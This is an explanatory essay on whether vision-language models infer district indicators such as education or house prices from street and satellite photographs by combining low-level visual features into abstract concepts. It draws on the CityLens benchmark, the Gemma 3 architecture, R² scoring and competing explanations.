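# Whether vision-language models build abstract concepts from simple visual features

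## How a vision-language model turns a photograph into an answer

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Such models caption pictures, read charts and receipts, and answer questions about what a photograph shows. Researchers have also used them to estimate, from photographs of a district's streets, facts that the photographs don't show directly, such as male life expectancy or the share of residents with a bachelor's degree. Some of the estimates are good, but it is unclear how a model arrives at them.

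*CityLens* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model works through levels of abstraction, but calls the validity of this hypothesis an open question. Under this hypothesis, the model detects concrete things such as greenery, vehicles and sidewalks (low-level features), combines them into abstract judgments such as "signs of poverty" (high-level concepts), and derives its estimate from those judgments. To judge the hypothesis, we need to know what steps the model takes between the photograph and the estimate.

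### The task

*CityLens* is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Each question gives the model one satellite image and ten street photographs of a district and asks for one indicator, the quantity to estimate. There are eleven indicators, among them GDP, house prices, violent crime, the share of people who commute by public transport, building height, mental health and the share of residents with a bachelor's degree. The districts come from 17 cities. Depending on the indicator, a district is a census tract, a comparable British statistical area, or simply the ground that one satellite image covers. (Google's Gemini models accept at most ten images, so they get nine street photographs.)

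The satellite image is 256 pixels wide, and each pixel covers about 4.7 metres, roughly the length of a car, so the image spans about 1.2 kilometres. Details as small as a broken window can only come from the street photographs.

The prompt gives the model the role of a professional analyst in a named city, lists things to consider, such as road infrastructure and visible traffic, and requests a single number. It also includes the sentence "No explanation is needed." The city's name and the list both matter for the hypothesis, because a model may already have a good deal of information about San Francisco before it processes the image, and if it mentions sidewalks, that may come from the prompt.

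Liu and colleagues show one case from San Francisco in which the true share of residents with a bachelor's degree is 0.62. Google's Gemma-3-12B answered 0.62, the larger Gemma-3-27B answered 0.38, and the smaller Gemma-3-4B answered 3.2. According to the printed prompt, the answer should be a decimal between 0 and 1, so 3.2 would be out of range. However, the caption gives the format for this case as 0.0 to 9.9, which allows 3.2.

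### From pixels to visual tokens

Gemma-3-4B is a convenient example because anyone can download and inspect its weights, and researchers have traced circuits inside it. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the general design, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) explains step by step how the model processes an image.

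Software first resizes a street photograph to a square of 896 by 896 pixels. Google DeepMind warn that small objects can disappear at this step, and an optional procedure that crops the image into several squares is meant to limit this loss. The model then divides the square into 4,096 patches, 64 across and 64 down, each measuring 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch is represented by 588 numbers, because it has 196 pixels with three colour values each.

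The part of the model called the vision encoder turns the patches into vectors. According to the configuration in the Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B*, this encoder has 27 layers and represents each patch as a vector of 1,152 numbers. A layer is one processing block of the network, not a level of abstraction. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each patch's vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the others. By the last layer, the vector for a patch of brick wall can therefore carry information about the whole street as well as the brick.

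The encoder is a version of SigLIP, a network that learned to match images with their accompanying texts. Those texts can contain words like "run-down" as well as "tree", so the training doesn't confine the encoder to concrete features. Its output could, in principle, already contain a judgment of neighbourhood decline before the language part of the model processes it. Google kept the encoder frozen while training the rest of the model and used the same encoder in the 4B, 12B and 27B versions. The gap between 0.62 and 0.38 in the San Francisco case must therefore have arisen after the encoder.

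The connector then averages the patch vectors in blocks of four by four, which reduces the grid to 16 by 16. It applies a linear map to expand each vector to 2,560 numbers, the width the language part uses. This produces 256 visual tokens, each centred on a square of 56 by 56 pixels. A broken window across the street may fill only part of a square, and the averaging blends it with the wall around it. The eleven images of a whole district produce 2,816 visual tokens.

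Visual tokens cannot be read directly as words. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) points out that in LLaVA, an older model with the same kind of encoder and connector, the connector's outputs have no meaning when decoded through the model's vocabulary, so decoding them would not produce a list such as "tree, parked car, cracked pavement".

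### Hidden states

The language decoder processes visual tokens and text tokens together in one long sequence, and produces the answer. In Gemma-3-4B it has 34 layers. Neo and colleagues write the work of a layer in such a decoder as a sum:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the vector at token position i after layer l. Attention adds a(i, l), which carries information from other positions. A feed-forward step adds f(i, l), which it computes from the vector at position i alone. Gemma also rescales the vectors before and after each of these steps, but this doesn't change the overall structure.

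The vector h(i, l) is a hidden state, and most of the evidence about what goes on inside these models concerns hidden states. A single photograph produces 256 of them at each of 34 layers, for a total of 8,704 unlabeled vectors of 2,560 numbers each. Because each layer adds to the previous vector instead of replacing it, information about a broken window can remain at the last layer even if nothing there uses it.

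Some positions cannot draw on all the others. Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, compares text to reading, where each word builds on the words before it, and an image to a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece connects with all the rest. Image tokens therefore cannot take in a question that comes after the image, as Gu and colleagues note. In a prompt that Liu and colleagues print for Cape Town, the question comes first, so the processing of the photographs can depend on it.

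Only five of the 34 layers (the 6th, 12th, 18th, 24th and 30th) give a position access to the entire sequence. In the other 29, a position can reach back only 1,024 tokens, or about four images. To make a judgment that draws on all ten street photographs, the model has to use those five layers or pass information from one image to the next.

After its final layer, the decoder converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for each of roughly 262,000 vocabulary entries and picks one as the next token. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, gives each digit its own token, so the decoder repeats this process several times to write "0.62".

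### One forward pass and written reasoning

Each of those rounds is a forward pass, one trip from the input through all the layers to one output token. Computation within a pass runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result that appears at layer 30 can get back to layer 5 only as text. If the model writes the result down, the written token becomes part of the input, and every layer can use it in the next pass. Written reasoning, the intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer, therefore gives the model more steps of computation.

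*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) examines how much computation a model can do without writing anything out. It counts the longest chain of elementary operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can perform between one token and the next. For Gemma 3 4B, the upper bound is 6,206 operations at the maximum input length. This bound is derived from the architecture, and the model may actually use far fewer.

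Theoretical work also describes what a model gains by writing intermediate text before it answers. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that a network's depth limits the number of serial steps it can perform when it answers at once, and that writing T tokens can raise that number to T. They also trained small networks on tasks such as composing permutations, and found that shallow networks succeeded with intermediate text, while networks without it needed great depth or failed outright. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the gain depends on how much the model writes. It is small if the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but considerable if the number grows in proportion to that length.

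A model may still be able to judge a street without writing out its reasoning. Going from broken windows and litter to "signs of poverty", and from there to a lower share of graduates, takes only a few dependent steps, and 34 layers are enough for that. So even when a *CityLens* prompt states that no explanation is needed, the model could be building abstract concepts from simple visual features internally. Liu and colleagues also tried a prompt that requires a summary of the strategy, a description of the images, a calculation and then the answer. Newer models often write out their reasoning without such a prompt. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a thinking mode that produces a reasoning trace before the reply.

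### Scoring the answers

The benchmark's main score is R², the coefficient of determination. It compares the model's errors with those of someone who gives the same answer for every district, namely the true average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0. A model that does worse than that gets a negative score, with no lower limit.

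Suppose three districts have true shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The squared deviations from the average add up to 0.08. Predictions of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 have squared errors that add up to 0.02, so R² is 0.75. Predictions of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have the right order and the right gaps, but each is 0.3 too high. Their squared errors add up to 0.27, so R² is about −2.4.

A model with a negative R² may still have extracted information from the images, for instance by ranking the districts well but missing the scale. Even zero can be hard to reach, because it is the score for always guessing the true average, which a model without labelled examples has to estimate. A few absurd answers can also lower the score sharply. For example, in one *CityLens* experiment, a small neural network fitted to a model's ratings of street features scored −10.6 on life expectancy. A high R² does not show how a model reached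 its answers. Two models could score 0.6 on the same districts, one by weighing signs of poverty and the other by recognising the neighbourhood.

### What "in layers" can mean

The idea that a network builds abstract concepts from concrete features is not new. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus studied which patterns in a photograph activated the units at each depth of an older, convolutional image classifier. Early layers responded to edges and corners, middle layers to textures, later layers to parts such as dogs' faces, and the last layers to whole objects. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, cite that work as a precedent for a similar trend in Gemma-3-4B, where fine visual patterns appear in early layers and objects and concepts in later ones.

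The older result covers the steps from edges to textures, parts and objects, and the hypothesis begins roughly at the next step, from objects to a concept like poverty. A broken window is already an object in a certain condition, so nobody disputes that networks can get from edges to windows. Objects also have a shape and a place in the picture, and the classifier was trained with labels for them, whereas "signs of poverty" has no outline. It may depend on ten photographs at once, and the same peeling paint can mean neglect in one city and age in another. Finding that networks assemble dogs from dog parts therefore leaves open whether they assemble poverty from windows, or whether they assemble it at all before giving a number.

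Part of the trouble is that the phrase "in layers" covers three different claims. One is about network depth. For example, broken windows might become detectable in the hidden states at layer 8, and signs of poverty at layer 20. Where each becomes detectable depends partly on how the model is designed. In the 12B version of Gemma 4, Google DeepMind replaced the vision encoder with a single matrix multiplication, so the decoder has to do the visual work that 27 encoder layers do in Gemma 3.

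Others may mean the order of the written steps, where the model lists the windows and then mentions poverty. That order can come from the prompt, as when the user asks for a description before a calculation, and the estimate may not depend on the description that accompanies it.

The multi-level hypothesis requires dependence, which is stronger than either. The concept "signs of poverty" depends on "broken windows" if changing the model's internal record of the windows, with everything else held fixed, changes its internal judgment of poverty. Under the hypothesis, the estimate in turn depends on that judgment. Within a single forward pass, the record must come before the judgment that depends on it, because a layer can only use what earlier layers supply. But coming first does not establish dependence. The model may compute a record of windows at layer 8 and a judgment of poverty at layer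 20 from the pixels by separate routes, just as the flu can cause both a cough and a fever without the cough causing the fever.

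## The multi-level hypothesis and the accounts that compete with it

In an appendix to *CityLens*, Liu and colleagues describe how they think a model may arrive at its estimates. Their example is the share of residents with a bachelor's degree. No street photograph shows how many people there have degrees, so the model has to rely on indirect signs. In their proposal, it does so in five steps:

1. It picks high-level concepts that are relevant to the indicator, such as signs of poverty and commercial activity.
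2. It detects low-level features that bear on those concepts, such as building density and greenery.
3. It combines the features into a judgment on each concept, for instance that the district shows few signs of poverty.
4. It checks these judgments against each other.
5. It derives the estimate from them.

The model goes from concepts to features between steps 1 and 2, then from features back to concepts in step 3. The process isn't circular, because a model can treat poverty as relevant to education before it has classified a particular district as poor or not.

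The architecture limits how far the choice of concepts can guide the search for features. In Gemma-3-4B, the vision encoder processes each photograph without access to the question, so it detects the same features whether the question is about degrees or building height. Only the decoder can give more weight to the features that matter for education. Some of the selection also comes from the prompt. In the San Francisco case, the prompt's list of things to consider included "neighbourhood condition", which is already close to a high-level concept.

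Liu and colleagues also expect that if the model misses a feature or invents one, its judgment of the concept will be off, and so will its estimate. In their examples, Gemma-3-4B missed street signs, reported people who weren't there and scored the greenery too low when rating the features of a street. In a written estimate of mental health, Gemma-3-12B focused on a few old houses and ignored many well-kept apartments by the beach. However, such errors would distort the estimate under any account in which features matter, so they don't favour this hypothesis over its rivals, of which there are at least five.

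### Overall image statistics

A model might go straight from the general look of a street to an estimate, without detecting windows or cars at all. Oliva and Torralba (2001), in *Modeling the Shape of the Scene*, showed that a program can classify scenes in this way. They began by asking 17 people to sort 81 photographs by overall structure, and told them to ignore objects and categories such as "street". Drawing on the criteria that people used, they settled on five properties:

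- naturalness
- openness
- roughness, which mainly reflects the size of the scene's major elements
- expansion, the degree to which lines converge in the distance
- ruggedness, the degree to which the ground departs from a flat horizon

The program measures these properties by breaking a photograph down into wave patterns. Fine waves capture small details and coarse waves capture large shapes, and every wave has an orientation. The score for a property is a weighted sum:

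s = Σ w(f) · A(f)²

Here A(f) is the strength of the wave with frequency and orientation f, and w(f) is its weight for the property being scored. For example, a horizon raises the score for openness, tall façades lower it, and kerbs that run towards a vanishing point raise the score for expansion.

To label a new photograph, the program finds the labelled photographs with the most similar scores. It chose the right category 89% of the time, with four categories of natural scene and four of urban scene (highways, streets, close-up views and tall buildings). That version recorded roughly where in the picture each pattern occurred. Without this information, the program got 86% right.

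A vision-language model could learn similar shortcuts. A suburb of detached houses and a district of apartment blocks differ in openness and in the size of their elements, and in many cities also in income and education. People may rely on the overall look of a scene too. Oliva and Torralba (2006) note in *Building the Gist of a Scene* that humans can recognise the gist of a new image in a single glance.

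But the method does much worse when two kinds of scene share a layout. Without information about position, it correctly classified 82% of scenes as indoor or outdoor, but only 75% when all the scenes were man-made, because rooms and streets both consist largely of vertical and horizontal lines. A neglected terrace and a well-kept one have almost the same layout, so overall statistics would probably leave out much of the difference between them. These statistics seem better suited to estimating building height than to judging neglect.

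### A concept already in the encoder's output

On another account, the vision encoder forms the abstract concepts and the decoder only reads them out. This is possible because SigLIP is trained on images and their accompanying texts. Since the encoder has no access to the question, it would have to record signs of poverty in every photograph, even when the user asks about building height. The decoder would then select the judgment relevant to the question.

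Liu and colleagues compared four models that differ only in their encoders. The model with CLIP, which learned from images paired with texts, produced the most useful ratings of street features. DINOv2, which learned from images alone, gave mixed results, while SigLIP and an encoder trained to classify photographs did poorly. The encoder clearly limits what information the decoder can use. But these models rated things like trees and sidewalks, so the comparison doesn't show where a judgment of poverty would arise. And if learning from texts were enough to produce such judgments, SigLIP, which also learned from images paired with texts, should have done better.

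Gemma-3-4B's encoder also processes photographs one at a time. It could judge that one street looks poor, but the decoder would still have to combine ten such judgments into one about the district. This account cannot be right for the 12B version of Gemma 4, which uses a single matrix multiplication instead of an encoder.

The multi-level hypothesis could be partly true even where the concept is present in the encoder's output. The encoder has 27 layers, and it might detect broken windows in earlier layers and use them to compute a representation of poverty in later ones. The two accounts conflict only if the encoder gets from pixels to "run-down" without using any representation of the windows, or if the decoder's choice of concepts is supposed to guide feature detection.

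### Recognising the place

Because the *CityLens* prompts name the city, a model could also rely mainly on what it has learned about that city. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may use their knowledge of typical values in different cities to estimate house prices and the share of graduates.

Models can often identify a city from the image alone. In *AI Sees Your Location—But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025), Huang, Huang and colleagues tested four models on 1,200 images from 111 cities in 43 countries. Accuracy in naming the city reached 53.8% and was substantially higher for economically developed and densely populated places. People may do something similar. *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities* (2025) reports that participants who rated unlabelled street images seemed to use their own city as a reference.

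Location can help a model estimate wealth. In *Platonic Representations for Poverty Mapping*, a language model wrote descriptions of African neighbourhoods from their location and the year. A system that combined such text with satellite images predicted household wealth better than systems that used images alone.

Tan (2026), in *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?*, tested this account on tasks from *CityLens*. Three models estimated the population of 150 areas in eleven cities, on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 9.9. Tan then replaced all the images of each area with images from another city, but left the original city's name in the prompt. A model that relied on the images should have become much less accurate. The share of estimates within one point of the true score fell by 20.5 percentage points for Qwen3.5 Flash. It fell by only 3.4 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite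 and rose by 3.3 for GPT-4o-mini, and both changes are within the margin of error. Tan concludes that these two models appeared to recognise the place instead of reading the scene.

But GPT-4o-mini had little accuracy to lose. The scores are percentile ranks, so always answering 5 would give an average error of about 2.5 points, and GPT-4o-mini was off by 2.76 even with the right images.

Gemini's result is more informative. Its average error was 2.18 with the images and the city's name, and 2.28 with the images alone. It did about as well with either source as with both, as we would expect if the photographs mainly helped it identify the city. But the evidence is weak, because the uncertainty interval for the swap extends to a loss of 13.8 points.

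The same models did use photographs when the answer was visible. When Tan replaced the photograph of a building with one of a different building, accuracy on building type fell by 59 to 67 percentage points, and the answers usually shifted towards the building in the new photograph.

Place recognition also makes experiments with edited photographs harder to interpret, because models recognise places by their features. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) reports that most models refer to signs, streets and roads when they explain where a photograph was taken. For photographs from Korea, *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) lists architecture, street layout, written text and trees among the things models mention. If a researcher removes the trees from a photograph and the model's estimate changes, the model may have responded to the missing greenery or mistaken the street for one in another city.

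### Separate cues

Alternatively, the model might detect concrete features, as in the multi-level hypothesis, but use each one directly in its estimate. Broken windows and litter would each lower the estimated share of graduates by a separate amount, without an intermediate judgment of poverty.

In one of Liu and colleagues' methods, a vision-language model rates 13 features, such as trees, sidewalks and façades, in every street photograph. A linear regression then predicts the indicator from the average ratings, and it generally does better than the same models' direct estimates. The regression contains no concept of poverty, so a vision-language model could in principle make its estimates without one too.

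In a simple linear form, with x₁ for broken windows and x₂ for litter, the separate-cue account is:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The multi-level hypothesis adds a concept c, which stands for signs of poverty:

c = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ and y = b + v·c

Substituting the expression for c gives y = b + v·a₁x₁ + v·a₂x₂, which has the same form as the first equation, with w₁ = v·a₁ and w₂ = v·a₂. So for one indicator in this simple case, no number of photographs and estimates can distinguish the two accounts.

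Estimates of several indicators can help show whether a model uses a concept such as poverty or only separate cues. Suppose broken windows count twice as much as litter in the model's judgment of poverty. If both features affect its estimates of the share of graduates and house prices only through that judgment, broken windows must count twice as much as litter in both estimates. Separate cues can have any weights, so the ratio could be 2 for one indicator and 0.5 for the other. Finding the same ratio for both would not prove that the model has a concept, because broken windows may really be twice as informative as litter about both indicators. The ratios could also differ if the model uses several concepts together.

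A concept can differ little from a sum of cues. *Measuring urban quality and change through the detection of physical attributes* describes a measure of urban decay for individual street segments in San Francisco, Mexico City and South Bend, Indiana, based on how often attributes such as deteriorated façades occur. The researchers deliberately built an abstract concept from separately detected features. A similar sum in a vision-language model would be a concept if the model stored it as one quantity and used it for various estimates, but only a set of cues if the model computed a different sum for each indicator.

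Some researchers doubt that counting objects is enough. In *From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence* (2025), GPT-4o used street images to estimate the lasting effects of redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to residents of certain American neighbourhoods. It did better than a conventional method that assigns pixels to categories. The paper attributes this to "holistic scene reasoning" that goes beyond object counts. But the conventional method measures how much of an image is tree or building and may miss details such as the condition of the paint, so GPT-4o could have done better because it had more useful visual cues. It might also have recognised the neighbourhoods.

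### A first impression that shapes the details

The order could also be reversed. The model might first form the impression that a street looks poor, and this impression might then affect what it detects. For example, it could register an ambiguous stain on a wall as damage because the street already seems run-down.

This resembles the reverse hierarchy theory of human vision, which Hochstein and Ahissar (2002) proposed in *View from the top*. They argue that we first become aware of a general interpretation of a scene and only then, if we need to, of the details, so that we see the "forest before trees". However, the theory describes the order in which things become conscious. Before that, the visual system has automatically and unconsciously built complex representations from simple ones. *Feedforward & Recurrent Streams in Visual Perception*, a summary by the Vision Sciences Society, says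 that earlier areas of the brain already represent the details to which awareness later returns. The theory is therefore compatible with a multi-level process, since a person could become aware of the whole scene first even though the brain had built its representation of the scene from details.

A vision-language model cannot return to earlier layers within a forward pass, but an abstract idea in the text can still influence how the model represents an image if the text comes before the image. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) studies this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, mostly with pictures of coloured shapes.

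They put a question before each picture, such as one about the shape to the left of a green square. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to tell from an object's hidden states whether the question was about that object. In Qwen, the probe performed at chance in the early layers and best in the middle to late ones. When the text only described the shapes, or there was no text, the probe stayed at chance in every layer.

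Next, they tested whether the model uses this mark of relevance. They compared the hidden states of the same object when the question was about it and when it wasn't, and averaged the differences over many pictures to get a vector they could add to other objects. If a picture contained one green shape and they added the vector to a blue cross, the model could answer that there were two green shapes. Such interventions changed about 60% of correct answers in the counting task and nearly all in tasks with yes/no or spatial questions. The vectors also worked on ordinary photographs.

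Later layers strengthened particular attributes. To measure this for the colour red, Song and colleagues took the average hidden state of red objects and subtracted the average over all objects:

v(red) = mean h(red objects) − mean h(all objects)

They then measured how far an object's hidden states pointed in this direction. An instruction to focus on colour strengthened the model's representation of colour more than that of shape, and an instruction to focus on shape did the opposite. When they froze the object's hidden states so that later layers could not change them, the model became less confident in the right answer.

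Findings about red crosses may not extend to signs of poverty. Also, the influence in these experiments came from the user's question, while a first impression would have to come from the photograph. The results fit the multi-level hypothesis just as well, since in its first step the question determines which concepts and features matter. To support the first-impression account, researchers would have to show that a judgment such as "this street looks poor" forms before the model has registered the stain on the wall, and then changes how it registers the stain.

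### What each account predicts

Three interventions would help tell these accounts apart. Researchers could edit the broken windows out of the photographs, suppress the model's internal representation of "signs of poverty" without changing its representations of windows and litter, or change the city's name in the prompt. The table shows how each intervention should affect the estimate if each account were the whole explanation.

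| Account | Broken windows removed | "Signs of poverty" suppressed | City's name changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-level hypothesis | Changes, because the judgment of poverty changes | Changes, while the records of windows and litter stay the same | Little or no change |
| Overall image statistics | Little change, because layout and texture stay much the same | No change | No change |
| Concept in the encoder's output | Changes if the encoder's judgment changes | Changes, even if the suppression takes place before the decoder's first layer | Little or no change |
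| Place recognition | No change, unless the windows helped to identify the place | No change | Moves towards what the model associates with the new city |
| Separate cues | Changes by the weight of the windows | No change | No change |
| First impression | Little change if the street still looks poor | Changes, and so do the records of windows and litter | Changes if the name affects the impression |

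Removing windows does little to distinguish the multi-level hypothesis from the separate-cues account, since the estimate should change under both. Suppressing the concept is more informative, because if the estimate stays the same, the model either has no such concept or doesn't use it for this indicator.

The effect of the city's name is harder to interpret than the table suggests. *UrbanFeel* (2025), a benchmark on the perception of city scenes, tested models on 100 street images under six made-up location labels. The labels shifted judgments of beauty and wealth in most models, but not in Phi-4. GPT-4o judged the streets much less wealthy when they were labelled "Paris" or "Milan", sometimes even less wealthy than when they were labelled "Cape Town". Simple recall of information about each city should have had the opposite effect. The paper suggests that an ordinary street may fall short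 of what the model associates with Paris. In other work that Tan cites, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a pattern closer to simple recall, in which adding the location lowered ratings of wealth and beauty for African cities and raised them for cities in Asia and North America.

Several of these accounts can be true together. If GPT-4o does compare the street with its expectations, for example, it is using both the photograph and its knowledge of the city. A model might also start from the typical share of graduates in San Francisco and adjust it for signs of poverty in the photographs. Overall image statistics could supply a first impression that helps the model find objects. Oliva and Torralba suggested something like this in 2001, when they proposed their method as a first stage for object detection. The mix may also vary between indicators, because a photograph can show building height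 directly but not life expectancy.

The multi-level hypothesis and the separate-cues account conflict only if each is meant to explain a feature's entire effect on an estimate. Broken windows could affect the estimate partly through a judgment of poverty and partly on their own. Suppose removing them raises the estimated share of graduates from 0.40 to 0.50, but only to 0.44 if researchers hold the model's judgment of poverty fixed. Then 0.06 of the increase depends on the judgment of poverty (the mediated effect), and the remaining 0.04 reaches the estimate by some other route.

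## Comparing predictions from listed features with predictions from whole images

Researchers can test whether low-level features, such as trees, vehicles and sidewalks, are enough to predict an indicator by using only a list of them. If they are enough, predictions from the list should be nearly as accurate as predictions from the whole images. If the list's predictions are much less accurate, the images contain useful information that the list lacks. In *CityLens*, Liu and colleagues made both kinds of prediction for the same indicators.

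### Thirteen scores per district

The list consists of a vision-language model's ratings of 13 features, averaged over a district's ten street photographs. The model scores the "presence or prominence" of people, bicycles, heavy vehicles, light vehicles, façades, windows and openings, roads, sidewalks, street furniture, trees, grass and shrubs, sky, and nature from 0.0 to 9.9. The regression that Liu and colleagues fit to these averages is a LASSO, which chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

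Σ (y − b − Σ wⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

Here y is the true value of the indicator for a district, xⱼ is the district's average score for feature j, and λ sets the penalty for large weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, dropping features that contribute little. To avoid testing the regression on districts it was fitted to, they split the districts into five groups and predicted each group with a regression fitted on the other four.

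They did this with 17 models. They also asked models with no training on the task to estimate the indicator from the whole images, either in its own units (direct estimates) or on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9 (normalised estimates).

Two further comparisons involve whole images and training. The first uses *UrbanVLP* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a system built to predict indicators from images. Hao, Chen and colleagues trained its encoders to match satellite and street images with generated descriptions, then froze the encoders and trained a small network to predict indicators from their output. For the second, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three vision-language models on labelled districts from outside the benchmark. The table gives R² for each approach.

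| Indicator | 13 scores, range over 17 models | UrbanVLP | 13 scores from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Whole images, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building height | 0.142 to 0.590 | 0.807 | 0.536 | 0.872 |
| Public transport | 0.238 to 0.567 | 0.551 | 0.483 | 0.502 |
| Driving alone to work | 0.198 to 0.525 | 0.446 | 0.308 | 0.628 |
| GDP | 0.190 to 0.517 | 0.717 | 0.468 | 0.628 |
| Population | 0.079 to 0.366 | 0.132 | 0.304 | 0.231 |
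| Bachelor's degrees | 0.001 to 0.311 | 0.422 | 0.195 | 0.442 |
| Access to healthcare | 0.172 to 0.310 | 0.382 | 0.261 | 0.364 |
| Life expectancy | 0.006 to 0.263 | 0.025 | 0.119 | not tested |
| Mental health | 0.096 to 0.251 | 0.403 | 0.166 | 0.418 |
| House prices | 0.036 to 0.243 | 0.559 | 0.104 | not tested |
| Violent crime | 0.007 to 0.110 | 0.149 | 0.053 | not tested |

Predictions from the list are best for things visible in a street, such as tall buildings, and worst for violent crime. Gemma-3-27B produced the most useful ratings, with an average of 0.338 over the eleven indicators, against 0.417 for UrbanVLP. Predictions from its ratings were better than UrbanVLP's on four indicators (population, public transport, driving and life expectancy). UrbanVLP's design also includes the coordinates of the street photographs, so its lead on the other indicators is not purely visual. In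 tests on Beijing, however, Hao and colleagues found that the coordinates improved R² by only 1.5% on average.

### Labels make the comparison uneven

The untrained estimates did far worse than the list, and most had an R² near or below zero. In one comparison on population, the direct estimates scored below −0.5, the normalised estimates −0.157 and the list 0.252. The list's 13 numbers came from the photographs, so its higher scores cannot be due to extra information.

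The likely explanation is that the regression was fitted to true values, while the models had to estimate the scale without them. In the earlier example of three districts, R² was about −2.4 because every prediction was 0.3 too high. A regression fitted to the labels would subtract 0.3, raising the score to 1 even though the model had extracted nothing new from the images. A regression could also spread out estimates that are in the right order but too close to the average. A fairer test would fit a line to the direct estimates, using the same labelled districts as the LASSO.

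Comparing the list with a fine-tuned model is fairer, because both use labels. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, predictions from whole images are better on seven of the eight indicators tested. For the share of residents with a bachelor's degree, R² is 0.195 with the list and 0.442 with the images. After fine-tuning, the newer Qwen3-VL-8B reached 0.536, but Llama3.2-VL-11B reached only 0.157. The images seem to contain useful information that is missing from the 13 scores. But the fine-tuned models also received a satellite image and a prompt that named the city, while the rating prompt included neither. Fine-tuning may also have taught the models features that the original model didn't use.

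Liu and colleagues also used the same 13 scores in regressors that can represent nonlinear relations and interactions between features. With Gemma-3-27B's ratings, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) raised R² for GDP from 0.463 to 0.563. But it lowered R² for bachelor's degrees from 0.297 to 0.256, and for violent crime from 0.077 to −0.335. They conclude that the main limit is the list of features, not the regression method. That is plausible for building height, which had 1,000 districts. But there were only 396 for violent crime and 193 for life expectancy, and flexible regressors often fail on so little data.

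Another experiment replaced the list with prose. A model wrote a caption for each street photograph, a language network called BERT turned the captions into vectors, and a regression on these vectors scored 0.350 on population, compared with 0.252 for the list. The captioning prompt included the city, the exact coordinates and the 13 scores, so the improvement could come from the location rather than from descriptions capturing something that scores miss. The improvement is also no larger than the differences between models, since the 13 scores from Mistral-small-3.1 reached 0.366 without any captions.

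### Earlier predictors built on lists

Researchers predicted poverty from lists of objects before vision-language models could rate it. In *Generating Interpretable Poverty Maps using Object Detection in Satellite Images*, Ayush, Uzkent and colleagues (2020) studied 320 villages and urban neighbourhoods in Uganda where a household survey had measured daily consumption per person. Each location in the survey data had been shifted by up to 5 kilometres to protect privacy, so they used satellite images of the surrounding 10 by 10 kilometres. A detector found 768,404 objects in these images, such as buildings, trucks and boats, and a regression predicted consumption from the counts.

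The squared correlation between predicted and actual consumption was 0.539, 31% better than existing methods with less interpretable features. (Squared correlation ignores errors of scale, so it is more lenient than R².) The detector found only about half of the buildings in ten images that Ayush and colleagues labelled by hand, so even a rough list can evidently beat features that a network has extracted from whole images. One reason may be that, with only 320 labelled places, fitting a few weights is easier than learning what matters in an image.

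In 2023, Fan, Zhang, Loo and Ratti applied a similar method to street photographs in *Urban visual intelligence*. According to *CityRiSE* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2026), they extracted the features with a computer vision model and predicted the indicators with a regression. The 13 features in *CityLens* come from *Urban visual intelligence*. In both cases, the researchers chose the features and fitted the regression. A good score therefore shows that the features are informative about a place, but not that a vision-language model uses them for its own estimates.

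### Scoring the middle level

All 13 features in *CityLens* are low-level. None measures signs of poverty, infrastructure quality or commercial activity, so the experiment leaves out the level that distinguishes the multi-level hypothesis from the separate-cues account. It also covers the low level thinly, because the scores record how prominent a feature is and not its condition. A façade with peeling paint and a freshly painted one could both get an 8. If predictions from the list are poor, we can conclude that the list is incomplete, but the model may still build its estimates from low-level features that aren't on it, such as broken windows.

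Predictions from the listed features can also be inaccurate because the model rates those features poorly. In the comparison of four vision encoders, the features stayed the same, but some encoders produced more useful ratings than others.

A more informative experiment would differ from *CityLens* in two ways. The model would rate high-level concepts as well as low-level features, and the regression would predict the model's own estimate instead of the true value. The hypothesis, after all, is about how the model reaches its estimate, whether or not the estimate is right. With x for the feature ratings and c for the concept ratings, the quantity of interest is

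Δ = R²(x and c together) − R²(c alone)

If the features affect the estimate only through the concepts, they should add almost nothing to the prediction once the concepts are known. Suppose concept ratings alone explain 0.60 of the variation in a model's estimates of the share of graduates. If adding the features raises this to 0.61, the multi-level hypothesis fits well. If it rises to 0.75, either some features affect the estimate without going through the concepts or the researchers left out a relevant concept. Under the separate-cues account, the increase, Δ, should be large, unless the features happen to have the same weights in this estimate as in the judgment of poverty.

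The features alone may predict the estimate as well as the concepts do. This would not count against the hypothesis, because if the model computes its judgment of poverty entirely from the rated features, the judgment cannot contain information that they lack. Δ is safer to rely on than the weight of any single feature, because the weights are unstable when features are correlated.

If the written rating of poverty is a noisy measure of the model's internal judgment, the features will help to reconstruct that judgment, and Δ will be positive even though the model uses no other route. Averaging repeated ratings would reduce this error. But a model may also consider poverty only when asked to rate it, and no regression on ratings can rule that out.

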